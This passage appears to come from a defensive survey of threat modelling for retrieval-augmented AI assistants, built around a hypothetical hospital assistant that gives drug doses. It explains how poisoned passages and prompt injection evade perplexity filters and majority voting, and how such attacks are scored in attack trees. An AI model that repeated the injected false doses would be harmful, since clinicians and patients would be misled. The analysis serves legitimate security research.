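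Current language models rarely write awkward text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 extracts from user posts that had promotional text added with 300 ordinary extracts of the same length. The altered extracts had lower perplexity on average, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to discard genuine posts and keep poisoned ones. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These results do not entirely refute RAGuard, because none of the detectors compared the two halves of a passage, which might reveal a promotional sentence at the end of someone else's post.

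Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against six attacks, two of which they designed to evade it, and report that it withstood both. Their mathematical guarantee is less convincing. It multiplies the rates at which the three tests miss poisoned passages, so if each test misses 30%, the combined miss rate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. But a fluent passage is likely to pass both perplexity tests, so the misses overlap, and in the worst case 30% of the poisoned passages get through. The guarantee also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the passages are genuine, but CorruptRAG's results with a single poisoned text are evidence against that.

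The filters can also reduce accuracy by removing genuine passages. At the paper's example threshold of 2.5%, the comparison of halves would flag up to 5% of ordinary texts, because it rejects both extremes. The other two tests would flag up to 2.5% each. Together, the three tests could remove up to 10% of the hospital's harmless passages, possibly including the only bulletin with the right dose. The last test is especially risky because a passage that answers the question should match it well.

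The hospital could instead ask a language model to judge each passage. Zhang and colleagues calculate that judging every search result would increase their agents' model calls by 33% to 61%, while judging only user-written pages would increase them by 7% to 11%. They also tried to recognise poisoned reports by comparing them with clean ones. This failed because a poisoned report differed from the clean report on the same question by only a few sentences, so the two were more alike than two clean reports on related questions.

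For doses, checking the numbers makes more sense than checking the style. Xu and colleagues mention RAGShield, which compares numerical claims across sources and over time. A dose that rises from 50 to 500 micrograms in one source while the others stay at 50 would stand out, however well the passage is written.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the language model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages, and software then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can affect only the answer from its own group and cannot discredit passages in other groups, because the model never reads the groups together.

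Suppose the hospital's assistant extracts a levothyroxine dose from each of five passages and accepts the dose with the most votes. The dose is 50 micrograms in every genuine passage that gives one, and 500 micrograms in every poisoned passage. The table shows the votes for 50 and 500, in that order.

| Poisoned passages | If all genuine passages give a dose | If only two genuine passages give a dose |
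|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1, correct | 2 to 1, correct |
| 2 | 3 to 2, correct | 2 to 2, tie |
| 3 | 2 to 3, wrong | 2 to 3, wrong |

The majority vote can withstand one poisoned passage but fails with three. If each passage had an independent 10% chance of being poisoned, three or more would be poisoned in only about 0.9% of cases. But the chances are not independent, because someone who can edit one staff page can usually edit three. In the *PoisonedRAG* experiments, forged texts made up 89% to 100% of the retrieved passages, so a majority vote would nearly always have confirmed the false answer. The hospital should group passages by source and give each source one vote, so that an attacker gains nothing by editing more pages from the same source.

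Free-text answers are harder to combine. In the paper's example, the software must treat "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha" as the same mountain. The hospital's software would likewise have to treat 50 micrograms and 0.05 milligrams as the same dose.

For some questions, the RobustRAG defence provably keeps the answer correct as long as an attacker controls only a limited number of passages. This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know exactly how the defence works. Xu and colleagues report that it covered 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice test but only 31–38% on a test with open answers. The assistant may still answer the remaining questions correctly under attack, but this is not guaranteed.

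Few other defences have been tested against an informed attacker. Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions. They also warn against ranking defences by their published success rates, because the attacker's access and budget differ between studies.

Separate answers can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. One bulletin may give the usual dose while another says to halve it for elderly patients. A model that reads both together can work out the right dose for an 80-year-old, but reading them separately would produce one answer with the usual dose and another with an instruction to halve an unknown dose. The method requires five model calls where an ordinary system needs one. The hospital could use it for simple questions about a standard dose and let the model read all passages together when the answer depends on several facts about the patient. A pharmacist would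 then need to review those answers, because they lack the protection of a vote.

### How realistic the attacks are

Many of these experiments arguably start with the hardest part already done. Zou and colleagues put the forged texts straight into the collection and knew the exact questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues consider such write access often unrealistic for private or curated collections. Their attack needs only a public post, but they did not test whether moderators would remove it or how long it would stay near the top of the search results. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak have no known victims.

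There is also evidence that false content lasts and reaches AI systems. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor whose hundreds of invented articles about Russian history went unnoticed on the Chinese Wikipedia for over a decade. They also cite Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke that was not written to deceive an AI system. Companies already pay marketers to get their products into chatbots' answers, and the supplement forum's moderators have seen hostile attempts to do the same. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, so they can try many times.

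How realistic an attack is depends on which condition is harder to meet. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a page has to compete with many others to be retrieved. The hospital's index is harder to get into, but once a forged bulletin is there, it may be one of only six or seven passages about a rare drug, and the retriever returns five. The hospital should therefore assume that P(retrieved) is close to 1 for rare drugs and concentrate on checking bulletins before they enter the index and answers before they reach a clinician.

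The hospital can also measure both factors instead of borrowing them from studies of other systems. Its analysts could add one false bulletin and several correct ones about an invented drug to a separate copy of the index, then ask 100 differently worded questions about the drug. If the retriever returns the false bulletin for 80 questions and the assistant repeats its dose for 20 of those, the factors are 0.8 and 0.25, and the attack succeeds for 20% of the questions. Repeating the test whenever the language model changes would show whether the new model is easier or harder to mislead.

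## How the threats combine, 2025 to 2026

An attacker who wants the hospital's assistant to state a wrong dose can use one threat or combine several. An attack tree records these options with OR and AND, but neither shows dependence, where one event makes another more likely. For example, if a parser fault labels a staff page as a manufacturer's bulletin, a false dose on that page is more likely to reach a clinician, although the attack can also succeed without the fault. Analysts who ignore dependence can underestimate a risk and choose the wrong defence.

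### One tree for a wrong dose

The root of the hospital's combined tree is "the assistant states a wrong dose". For that to happen, a false record must be in the index, the retriever must return it, and the language model must use its dose. These three conditions are joined by an AND. The false record can enter the index in four ways, which belong under an OR.

| Branch | Steps that must all happen |
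|---|---|
| Source | An attacker takes over a lapsed web address and publishes a forged bulletin there |
| Storage | An attacker gets write access to the index and changes a record |
| Schema | A manufacturer redesigns its page, and the parser fills in the wrong unit |
| Content | Someone edits a genuine staff page, and the false entry passes for a colleague's work |

Only the schema branch can happen without an attacker. In all four cases, the false dose still has to get through the retriever and the language model. A step that many attack paths share is a choke point, because one control there hinders all of them.

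The hospital's earlier cost figures show why this matters. The lapsed address costs an attacker $53, the staff page $170 and the index $2,100. Suppose the assistant's software compares every dose in an answer with limits set by the hospital's pharmacists, and an attacker has to spend an additional c dollars to get around this check. The cheapest attack then costs

min(53 + c, 170 + c, 2,100 + c) = 53 + c

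If c is $1,000, the cheapest attack rises from $53 to $1,053, compared with $170 if the hospital only removed lapsed addresses.

The table shows which branches each control hinders.

| Control | Source | Storage | Schema | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lapsed web addresses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Require a second employee to approve staff edits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Verify the hashes of index entries | No | Yes | No | No |
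| Reject records without a unit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Check doses against the limits before they enter the index | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check doses against the limits in every answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer check also works if an intruder, instead of planting a false record, pushes the current bulletin down the ranking so that the assistant relies on one with an outdated, excessive dose. But it catches only doses outside the limits. If the limits for levothyroxine are 12.5 and 300 micrograms, the check catches a change from 50 to 500 but misses one from 50 to 100. If an attacker settles for the smaller error, c is zero. Anyone who can edit the limits can switch off the check for all four branches, so the index administrators should not have access to the limits.

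### A schema fault that helps a poisoned page

Suppose the hospital has changed its retriever to favour manufacturers' bulletins and added a source filter that removes most staff pages before the language model reads them. The parser recognises a bulletin by its layout, and a few staff pages happen to share it.

The probabilities here are invented. A staff page contains a false dose with probability 0.3. Normally, the retriever returns the passage for a relevant question with probability 0.2, and the filter lets it through with probability 0.1. In 5% of cases, the parser labels the page as a manufacturer's. The retriever then returns the passage with probability 0.6, and the filter always lets it through. The probability that a false dose reaches the language model is

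0.3 × (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 1) = 0.0147

An analyst who treats retrieval and filtering as independent would first average each over all pages. The average probability of retrieval is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.22, and that of passing the filter is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. Multiplying these gives

0.3 × 0.22 × 0.145 = 0.0096

This figure is about a third too low because the same mislabelled pages are both easier to retrieve and certain to pass the filter. They make up 5% of the pages but account for about 61% of the risk.

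The size of the error follows a simple rule. Let q be the frequency of the fault, Δr the amount by which it raises the probability of retrieval, and Δf the amount by which it raises the probability of passing the filter. The product of the averages is too low by

q × (1 − q) × Δr × Δf = 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0171

Adding this to 0.22 × 0.145 gives 0.049, the correct probability that a poisoned page is both retrieved and passed. If the fault affected only the retriever, Δf would be zero and multiplying the averages would give the correct probability. Analysts therefore need to look for faults that weaken two or more steps at once.

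The error can also change the hospital's priorities. Suppose the hospital can afford either to fix the parser or to halve the probability that a staff page is poisoned. Fixing the parser reduces the risk from 0.0147 to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0060, while halving the probability of poisoning reduces it to about 0.0074, so the hospital should fix the parser. The analyst who multiplied averages would expect a remaining risk of 0.0060 after the parser fix and 0.0048 after halving the probability of poisoning, and would wrongly recommend the second option.

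Both calculations assume that the fault occurs by accident. An employee who discovers that layout determines the label can copy the manufacturer's layout every time. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.18, about 12 times as high.

To include the fault in an attack tree, the analyst can split the content branch into correctly labelled pages and mislabelled pages. A page cannot be in both groups, so the analyst adds the two probabilities, 0.0057 and 0.0090, instead of using the usual OR formula for independent events.

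Shared software can create the same kind of dependence. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collected 93 threats to machine learning and examined 854 software repositories. It found dense clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries and model hubs. If the hospital's parser and its embedding step use the same flawed library, one attack could compromise both, so an analyst should not multiply their probabilities of failure as if they were independent.

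### A scored tree for a hospital assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) presents attack–defence trees for an assistant more complex than the hypothetical hospital's. The assistant is a representative design, not a product in use. Patients and clinicians type questions into a web application. An orchestrator, a program that plans and carries out tasks, collects health records from the hospital's platform and calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases. It then sends a prompt to a language model and passes on the answer.

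The model has eight trust boundaries, and the researchers treat every data flow that crosses one as a possible attack route. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), their companion study of the same assistant, explains that they assume flows within a boundary are secure. That assumption would hide the fault in the previous example, because the mislabelling happens inside the pipeline team's own parser.

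They drew one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. Most paths consist of preconditions followed by an execution step, joined by an ordered AND. To inject a prompt, for instance, the attacker must first gain control over what reaches the language model and then insert the instructions.

Data poisoning appears in three places in the tree for medical procedures. An attacker can hide instructions in an outside knowledge base, put false data into the orchestrator's memory or corrupt the model's training data. According to the companion study, an attacker can corrupt training data only if they have access to it, the model is retrained on a schedule and filtering is weak. The hypothetical hospital's classifier meets all three conditions because it is retrained every night on bulletins that outsiders can alter, and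 validation checks only the bulletins' form.

To score the attack steps, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. For each step, they looked for a published flaw in other software that resembled it and reused the part of its score that measures how easy it is to exploit:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

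AV (attack vector) depends on how close the attacker has to get, AC on how complex the attack is, PR on the privileges it requires, and UI on whether another person has to do something, such as click a link. A simple attack over the internet that needs no login and no action by another person scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the maximum. If the attack is complex, AC falls from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers the score to 2.22.

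At an OR node, they take the highest score, because the attacker chooses the easiest option. At an AND node, ordered or not, they take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They add the harm, such as 3.60 for altered medical advice, only at the root, so that a path with many steps doesn't count it several times.

For prompt injection, an attacker can gain control over what reaches the model in five ways: taking over a user's device (3.89), hijacking an account (2.84), being a malicious authorised user (2.84), intercepting the web connection (2.22) or stealing an access key (2.07). The highest of these scores is 3.89 and the injection itself also scores 3.89, so the path scores min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89. Adding 3.60 and rounding up gives 7.5, which counts as high.

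The researchers then modelled each defence as a change to one or more of the four factors. Multi-factor login, for example, raises the privileges that an account hijacker needs. They also rated each defence's cost from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). The table shows the results for prompt injection.

| Defences | Gaining control | Injection | Path | Final score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
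| Secure users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Secure all five ways of gaining control | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard only the prompt, for example by separating instructions from data | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Secure all five, and have a person approve high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Securing only the devices helps little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. Once the five ways of gaining control are secure, human approval doesn't lower the score further, because the lower of the two values is already 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still see a use for it as a last safeguard. When they ran the same comparison for attacks on the orchestrator, controls on the execution step alone reduced the score from 7.5 to 5.3, and securing the preconditions as well did not reduce it further.

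The prompt-injection path has a serious gap for data pipelines because it requires the attacker to control an account, a device, a key or a connection, even when the instructions come from a poisoned knowledge base. A stranger who publishes a false bulletin needs none of these, and EchoLeak required only an email. If an analyst adds the stranger's route as a separate branch, securing all five ways of gaining control leaves the overall score at 7.5, because the new branch still scores 3.89. Guarding the prompt would reduce the overall score to 5.9 and become the better choice.

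The scoring rules can also make a system look safer when an attacker gains another way in. The researchers count the injection as complex if most ways of gaining control are complex, or if there is a tie. They call the tie rule conservative, but complexity lowers the score. If an attacker has one easy way in, the path scores 3.89. Adding a second, complex way in creates a tie, which lowers the injection's score to 2.22 and the final score from 7.5 to 5.9. An analyst can avoid this by scoring each way in together with the injection that follows it, then taking the highest result.

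The trees also show that a shared weakness isn't always a choke point. All seven branches for blocking access to records have the same preconditions, including weak authentication, which scores 3.89. Fixing the authentication would not lower any of the seven path scores, because outside programs could still send unlimited requests, a weakness that also scores 3.89. The attacker can get around the fix because these preconditions are joined by an OR. Steps joined by an AND, such as retrieval in the hypothetical hospital, can't be bypassed this way.

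### Different attacks with the same score

Thirteen of the 15 branches in the three trees have a final score of 7.5, which makes them hard to rank. Mansour Bahar and Wazan predicted this kind of problem in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They applied CVSS and three other scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, and concluded that the scores varied too little to tell the attacks apart.

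Of the eight evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misjudges it, five scored 7.5 and three scored 5.9, and the only factor that differed was complexity. The scores of the eight prompt injections ranged more widely, from 5.9 to 9.3, but all of them worked over a network and none affected availability, so those two factors did not help to rank them.

Some of this uniformity may come from the method. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three language models score the attacks, averaged the results, which tends to reduce differences, and checked the reasoning themselves. One model gave two attacks identical scores until the researchers asked for distinct ones, and another applied the user interaction factor incorrectly. The researchers also tested the method on nine older software flaws with published scores. The models' CVSS answers matched completely for seven, but the models may have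 seen those scores in training. The arithmetic also contains errors. One attack is listed at 5.4, but the CVSS formula gives 3.7 for the same factors.

The main criticism holds despite these weaknesses, because Nagaraja and Bahsi took their scores from published flaws and got even less variation. They attribute the clustering to mostly studying attacks that work over a network without special access, and to assigning each goal a single type of harm. Two paths with a score of 7.5 may need completely different defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi think CVSS becomes more useful when analysts score whole paths, because the tree shows where the attacker's effort lies and how much each defence reduces the score.

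This reply is convincing about where to put defences but not about the scores. Taking the highest or lowest leaf score always returns one of the existing scores, so it cannot distinguish attacks that the leaf scores do not. The method also ignores the number of steps, so a path with ten required steps that each score 3.89 gets the same result as a path with one such step. If each step succeeded independently with probability 0.5, the ten-step path would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

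Monitoring and logging do not change a path's score either, because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed once. Even an append-only log that let the hospital find every altered dose within an hour would leave the score unchanged. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat such measures separately, as ways to limit the damage.

In the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi rated the likelihood of the same five ways of interfering with medical procedures, from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). They considered the technical difficulty and how much an attacker would need to know about clinical procedures. The two methods produce different rankings.

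| Attack | Likelihood, 1 to 5 | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 4 | 7.5 |
| Taking over a session with the language model | 3–4 | 7.5 |
| Intercepting the web connection | 3 | 5.9 |
| Manipulating the orchestrator | 2–3 | 7.5 |
| Tampering with the model, including poisoning | 2–3 | 7.5 |

Intercepting the connection ranks in the middle by likelihood but last by CVSS. One probable reason is that the CVSS formula has no factor for knowledge of the hospital's procedures, which an attacker would need to misdirect the orchestrator. A hospital that used only one of these methods could spend its money differently from one that used the other.

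### Attackers who help each other

Two attackers with different goals can also make each other's work easier. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on attackers who coordinate so that one attack improves another. They found 28 papers in which poisoning affected a later attack on the finished model, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped another.

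Several of the earlier papers show that poisoning can strengthen attacks on privacy. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This works because models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for instance by making more confident predictions. Poisoned records can make a model memorise unusual examples more strongly, which widens this difference. Other papers report that poisoning helped attackers infer sensitive attributes, the make-up of the training data or the records themselves.

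Duddu and colleagues developed a guideline for predicting such combinations. An analyst lists what the first attack changes, such as the number of rare examples in the training data or the attacker's knowledge of the model, then checks whether those changes help or hinder the second attack. The researchers tested the guideline on five combinations they had not found in earlier work, each with two sets of images. The table gives the results for the two sets in order.

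| First attack | Second attack | Measure | Without the first attack | With the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Copying the model | Agreement between copy and original | 89.6%, 66.6% | 84.4%, 40.1% |
| Copying the model | Telling whether a group made up 45% or 55% of the training data | Accuracy | 70%, 55% | 99%, 93% |
| Reconstructing training images | Membership inference | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.01 | 1.5%, 2.5% | 3.5%, 2.8% |
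| Reconstructing training images | Inferring a sensitive attribute | Area under the curve (50 is guessing, 100 is perfect) | 69.3, 62.9 | 74.0, 67.4 |
| Reconstructing training images | Telling whether a group made up 50% or 90% of the training data | Accuracy | 63.4%, 60.3% | 87.7%, 75.3% |

The first row shows results for the lowest poisoning rate and the largest number of queries. Poisoning made copying the model less effective, as the guideline predicted. The other four combinations helped the second attacker, also as predicted, although the gain in membership inference was small. That gain was largest when reconstructed images made up half of the attacker's own data and shrank when they made up three quarters, probably because errors in the reconstructions added up.

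The poisoning experiment is hard to interpret. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, the original model's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2% on one set of images and from 62.2% to 33.7% on the other. An attacker's copy of a badly damaged model may be poor for that reason alone. The paper also gives the poisoning rates as 0.05% to 0.2% in the text but 5% to 20% in the results table, and the larger figures better fit the drop in accuracy.

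None of the five tests shows that poisoning strengthens a privacy attack, so that claim rests on the earlier papers. Duddu and colleagues note that their guideline relies on correlations and expert judgement, and that five tests cannot establish how well it works in general.

The hypothetical hospital currently faces little risk from such a combination, because its classifier learns from drug records, most of which are public. The threat would become serious if the hospital began training the classifier on past prescriptions. A stranger who could only publish a forged bulletin might then help someone who can query the classifier find out whether a certain patient's prescription was in the training data. The two might never meet, since one could sell the opportunity to the other. The hospital's threat model should therefore list what each attacker can do alone and what any two could do together.

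A second attacker who already has all the training data gains nothing from an accomplice who reconstructs it. A data engineer at the hospital would be in this position, and access controls would reduce the risk more than any defence against collusion.

### What the numbers on the leaves can support

Numbers on the leaves of an attack tree may look more reliable than they are. Even experts who score a known flaw can disagree, as they did over EchoLeak. A CVSS score isn't a probability, so a step that scores 3.89 isn't 1.75 times as likely to succeed as one that scores 2.22. The hospital's dollar amounts and probabilities are easy to interpret, but they are invented.

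A ranking can still be sound if it doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In the companion study, Nagaraja and Bahsi multiplied likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, for four risks to patients. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness came first (4 × 5 = 20), followed by corrupted medication advice (4 × 4 = 16), unauthorised procedures (3 × 4 = 12) and confusion between patients (3 × 3 = 9). It is doubtful whether multiplying such ratings means anything, because nobody knows whether the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. But each risk is rated at least as high on both scales as the one after it, so the order would stay the same however large the steps are, as long as the individual ratings are right.

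The ranking of defences against prompt injection is less stable. Securing all five ways of gaining control scored 5.3, better than the 5.9 for guarding the prompt. This advantage depends partly on the assumption that stricter encryption forces an attacker to obtain some privileges before intercepting the web connection. Without that assumption, interception keeps its score of 2.22, the path also scores 2.22, and both sets of defences score 5.9. Guarding the prompt could then be preferable, since some of its controls are very cheap. Its benefit is also assumed, because the study contains no experiments on whether the guards work.

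The hospital can use the same method, changing one estimate at a time, to test its choice between fixing the parser and halving the poisoning of staff pages. The table shows the remaining risk after each measure.

| Estimate changed | Risk after fixing the parser | Risk after halving the poisoning | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0060 | 0.0074 | Fix the parser |
| Page poisoned with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | Fix the parser |
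| Page poisoned with probability 0.6 | 0.0120 | 0.0147 | Fix the parser |
| Parser mislabels 2% of pages instead of 5% | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | Halve the poisoning |
| Parser mislabels 10% of pages | 0.0060 | 0.0117 | Fix the parser |
| Filter passes 5% of correctly labelled pages instead of 10% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | Fix the parser |
| Filter passes 20% of correctly labelled pages | 0.0120 | 0.0102 | Halve the poisoning |

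The probability that someone poisons a page is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on people the hospital knows nothing about. It has no effect on this choice, since it multiplies both results equally. The choice does depend on how often the parser mislabels pages. Fixing the parser is better if the rate q satisfies

½ × [(1 − q) × 0.02 + q × 0.6] > 0.02

which is the case when q is above about 3.4%. The filter matters too. If it passes more than about 14% of correctly labelled staff pages, halving the poisoning becomes the better measure.

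Changing one estimate at a time can miss cases in which two are wrong together. The ranking reverses if the parser mislabels only 4% of pages and the filter passes 13%, though neither change alone would reverse it. The hospital should therefore also try combinations of plausible values.

The hospital can measure both rates. It could compare the labels of 1,000 randomly chosen staff pages with the pages themselves. If 50 had the wrong label, the true rate would probably lie between 3.8% and 6.5%, which is above the threshold. If it checked only 100 pages and found five wrong labels, the true rate could easily be 2%, and it would need to check more pages before deciding. To measure the filter, it could run correctly labelled staff pages through it and count how many pass.

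## Tests of threat modelling itself, 2015 to 2026

Even careful estimates leave out any threat that is missing from the attack tree. Researchers have therefore tested how many threats analysts find and how many they miss. Others have built catalogues of known attacks and software that generates attack trees to make omissions less likely.

### Students with a checklist

In 2015, 16 years after the STRIDE memo, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen noted in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that nobody had yet measured how much effort STRIDE takes or how well it works. They observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science, 41 of whom worked in ten teams on a newspaper publisher's online system that had no security controls yet. Each team applied STRIDE with Microsoft's ready-made threat trees and wrote up the threats it found. Two security experts then marked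 every reported threat as correct or wrong and counted the threats each team had missed.

| | Average of the ten teams | Team with the most correct threats | Team with the fewest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Wrong threats | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 78% | 53% |
| Share of applicable threats found | 35% | 96% | 13% |

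About four in five reported threats were correct, but on average the teams missed nearly two thirds of those they could have found. Eight of the ten teams found less than 40%, while one found almost all of them but also reported 15 false alarms.

The student teams needed 25.1 person-hours on average, split about equally between finding threats and writing them up. They found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 when writing time is included. The hospital's STRIDE list has 81 entries. At the students' pace, its analysts would need 45 hours to find that many correct threats, not counting writing time. Extra hours may not help much, since the teams that spent longer did not find more.

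Professionals might do better than students, but the gap may be smaller than expected. Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most of Microsoft's practitioners had no more than two hours of training in threat modelling, less than these students received.

The marking method is a bigger problem for data pipelines. The experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's trees, and as missed only if the trees contained it. Microsoft wrote those trees for ordinary software, so a team could have lost marks for reporting a false bulletin on a manufacturer's genuine website as a threat, but would have lost none for overlooking poisoned training data. The 35% therefore measures how well students apply an existing list and doesn't test how well that list fits a system that learns from data.

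### Changing the order of the search

Some researchers have tried to improve STRIDE by changing how analysts go through the diagram. In one variant, analysts examine each component separately, and in another they examine pairs of interacting components. The second looks promising for pipelines, where a wrong unit often arises between two steps that each work correctly. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018) describes a controlled experiment with both variants. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the analysis with new participants and found no significant difference in the share of correct threats or in the number found per hour. The teams that examined pairs did slightly better, but this could be chance. Neither measure includes missed threats, so the hospital can't conclude that analysts miss the same number with both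 variants.

The point at which analysts start to think about risk may matter more. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues used two industrial case studies to compare STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that considers risk from the beginning. Participants found threats at the same rate with both, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. In their earlier report, Tuma and colleagues (2019) add that participants who left risk until the end found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Two case studies are not much evidence, but they suggest that the hospital's analysts should begin with the wrong dose and trace the data backwards, rather than with the first box in the drawing.

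Finding a threat is only useful if someone acts on it. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a case study that recorded 21 challenges in adopting threat modelling across five agile development projects at one company. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) interviewed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, to study whether the reports that threat modelling tools generate help readers to act. They describe their study as the first on this question.

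These studies provide little evidence on how attack trees compare with STRIDE, but an organisation can use both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology does so in CSWP 35, a worked threat model of a genomic data workflow. The hospital could use this model as a template, because genomic data also passes through several steps before anyone relies on it. However, a worked example cannot show how many threats the combined methods miss.

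### Catalogues of known attacks

Analysts can check their own list of threats against a published catalogue. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, was one of the first for machine learning. It sorts attacks by tactic and technique, following ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for ordinary computer systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, maintains a Top 10 list of risks for language-model applications. The 2025 edition reflects a consensus among practitioners. Nouyep and colleagues point out that neither catalogue distinguishes the stages of a RAG pipeline. An analyst at the hospital can learn from the catalogues that poisoning exists, but has to work out whether to look for it at the collector, the parser or the index.

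Two other sources deal more directly with the pipeline. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its online AI Exchange, covers the environment in which developers collect data and train models. OWASP argues that a RAG system's stored passages need the same security controls as training data because they also control the model's behaviour. Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, in *ADMIn* (2024), divide attacks into those on data, on the model and on its inputs, and link them to the steps of developing AI software. The table shows the closest match in each source for each of the five threats to the hospital's pipeline.

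| Threat | OWASP Top 10 | Kumar and colleagues | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning | Monitor the training data for statistical anomalies |
| Schema mismatch | None | None | General data quality checks |
| Source interception | Supply chain | Man-in-the-middle attack or data poisoning | Hash the entries of data sets that consist of links |
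| Storage tampering | Data and model poisoning | Data poisoning, by changing or deleting records | Restrict access, log changes and check integrity |
| Poisoned retrieved content | Prompt injection, or vector and embedding weaknesses | Prompt injection | Protect stored passages like training data |

The schema mismatch is the weakest row. A catalogue of attacks has no obvious place for a fault that usually happens by accident, so a team working only from one would probably leave the wrong default unit to its quality engineers.

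### FRAME and its scores

Catalogues leave the ranking to the analyst. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes an automated method for this. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker and the harm that different failures would cause. For each attack on its list, the software then calculates a risk score from 0 to 10:

risk = feasibility × success rate × impact × 10

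It calculates an attack's feasibility by multiplying the scores of all the conditions the attack depends on, such as access to the training data, and rescaling the result. Each additional uncertain condition therefore lowers the score. The CVSS trees in the previous section, by contrast, did not account for the number of steps.

The success rates come from records of experiments, which a language model extracted from research papers. When Shapira and colleagues checked 50 of these records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so the software may find few close matches for a prescription classifier. In that case, it uses less similar systems and gives them less weight.

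Shapira and colleagues applied FRAME to six real systems, including an email malware filter and a model that scores product reviews. Three experts on attacks against machine learning rated its overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. But they had seen FRAME's ranking before they rated it, which makes agreement more likely. A better test would compare FRAME's ranking with one the experts made before seeing it. None of the six systems was a RAG assistant, so the results are more relevant to the hospital's classifier than to a RAG assistant.

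The arithmetic also needs correcting before anyone relies on it. To show the effect of a defence, FRAME multiplies the old risk score by the attack's success rate after the defence, but the old score already includes a success rate. Suppose an attack has a score of 6 and succeeds half the time, and a useless defence leaves that rate at 0.5. FRAME's new score would be 6 × 0.5 = 3, although nothing has improved. The calculation should divide by the old success rate as well:

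6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 6

The printed impact formula also has an error. It multiplies values of one minus the severity, so the impact would fall as the harm grew. This contradicts the explanation beside the formula.

### What a catalogue of RAG risks covers

Besides the 41 risks already mentioned, the RAG catalogue by Nouyep and colleagues contains 38 attacks and 72 mitigations from the same 43 publications. It links each attack to the part of the system it enters through, the weakness it exploits and the harm it causes. Forty-three of the mitigations are meant to prevent attacks, 20 to detect them and nine to respond to them.

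No organisation needs the whole catalogue, so a filter adapts it to a particular system using six properties: the type of data, how open the sources are, how exposed the network is, whether the assistant remembers conversations, where the language model runs and whether the assistant can take actions. A property's value can remove a risk, mark it as less or more serious, or add a part of the system that attackers could target.

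The hospital's assistant uses only text, which removes one risk specific to knowledge graphs and four specific to images and other media. It doesn't remember conversations, which removes one more and leaves 35 of the 41 risks. If the hospital rents its language model from a cloud provider, the filter marks three confidentiality risks as more serious. In the researchers' own example, a shop's search engine for text and images, 40 risks remain. The researchers accept that the filter is more useful for telling risks apart than for shortening the list.

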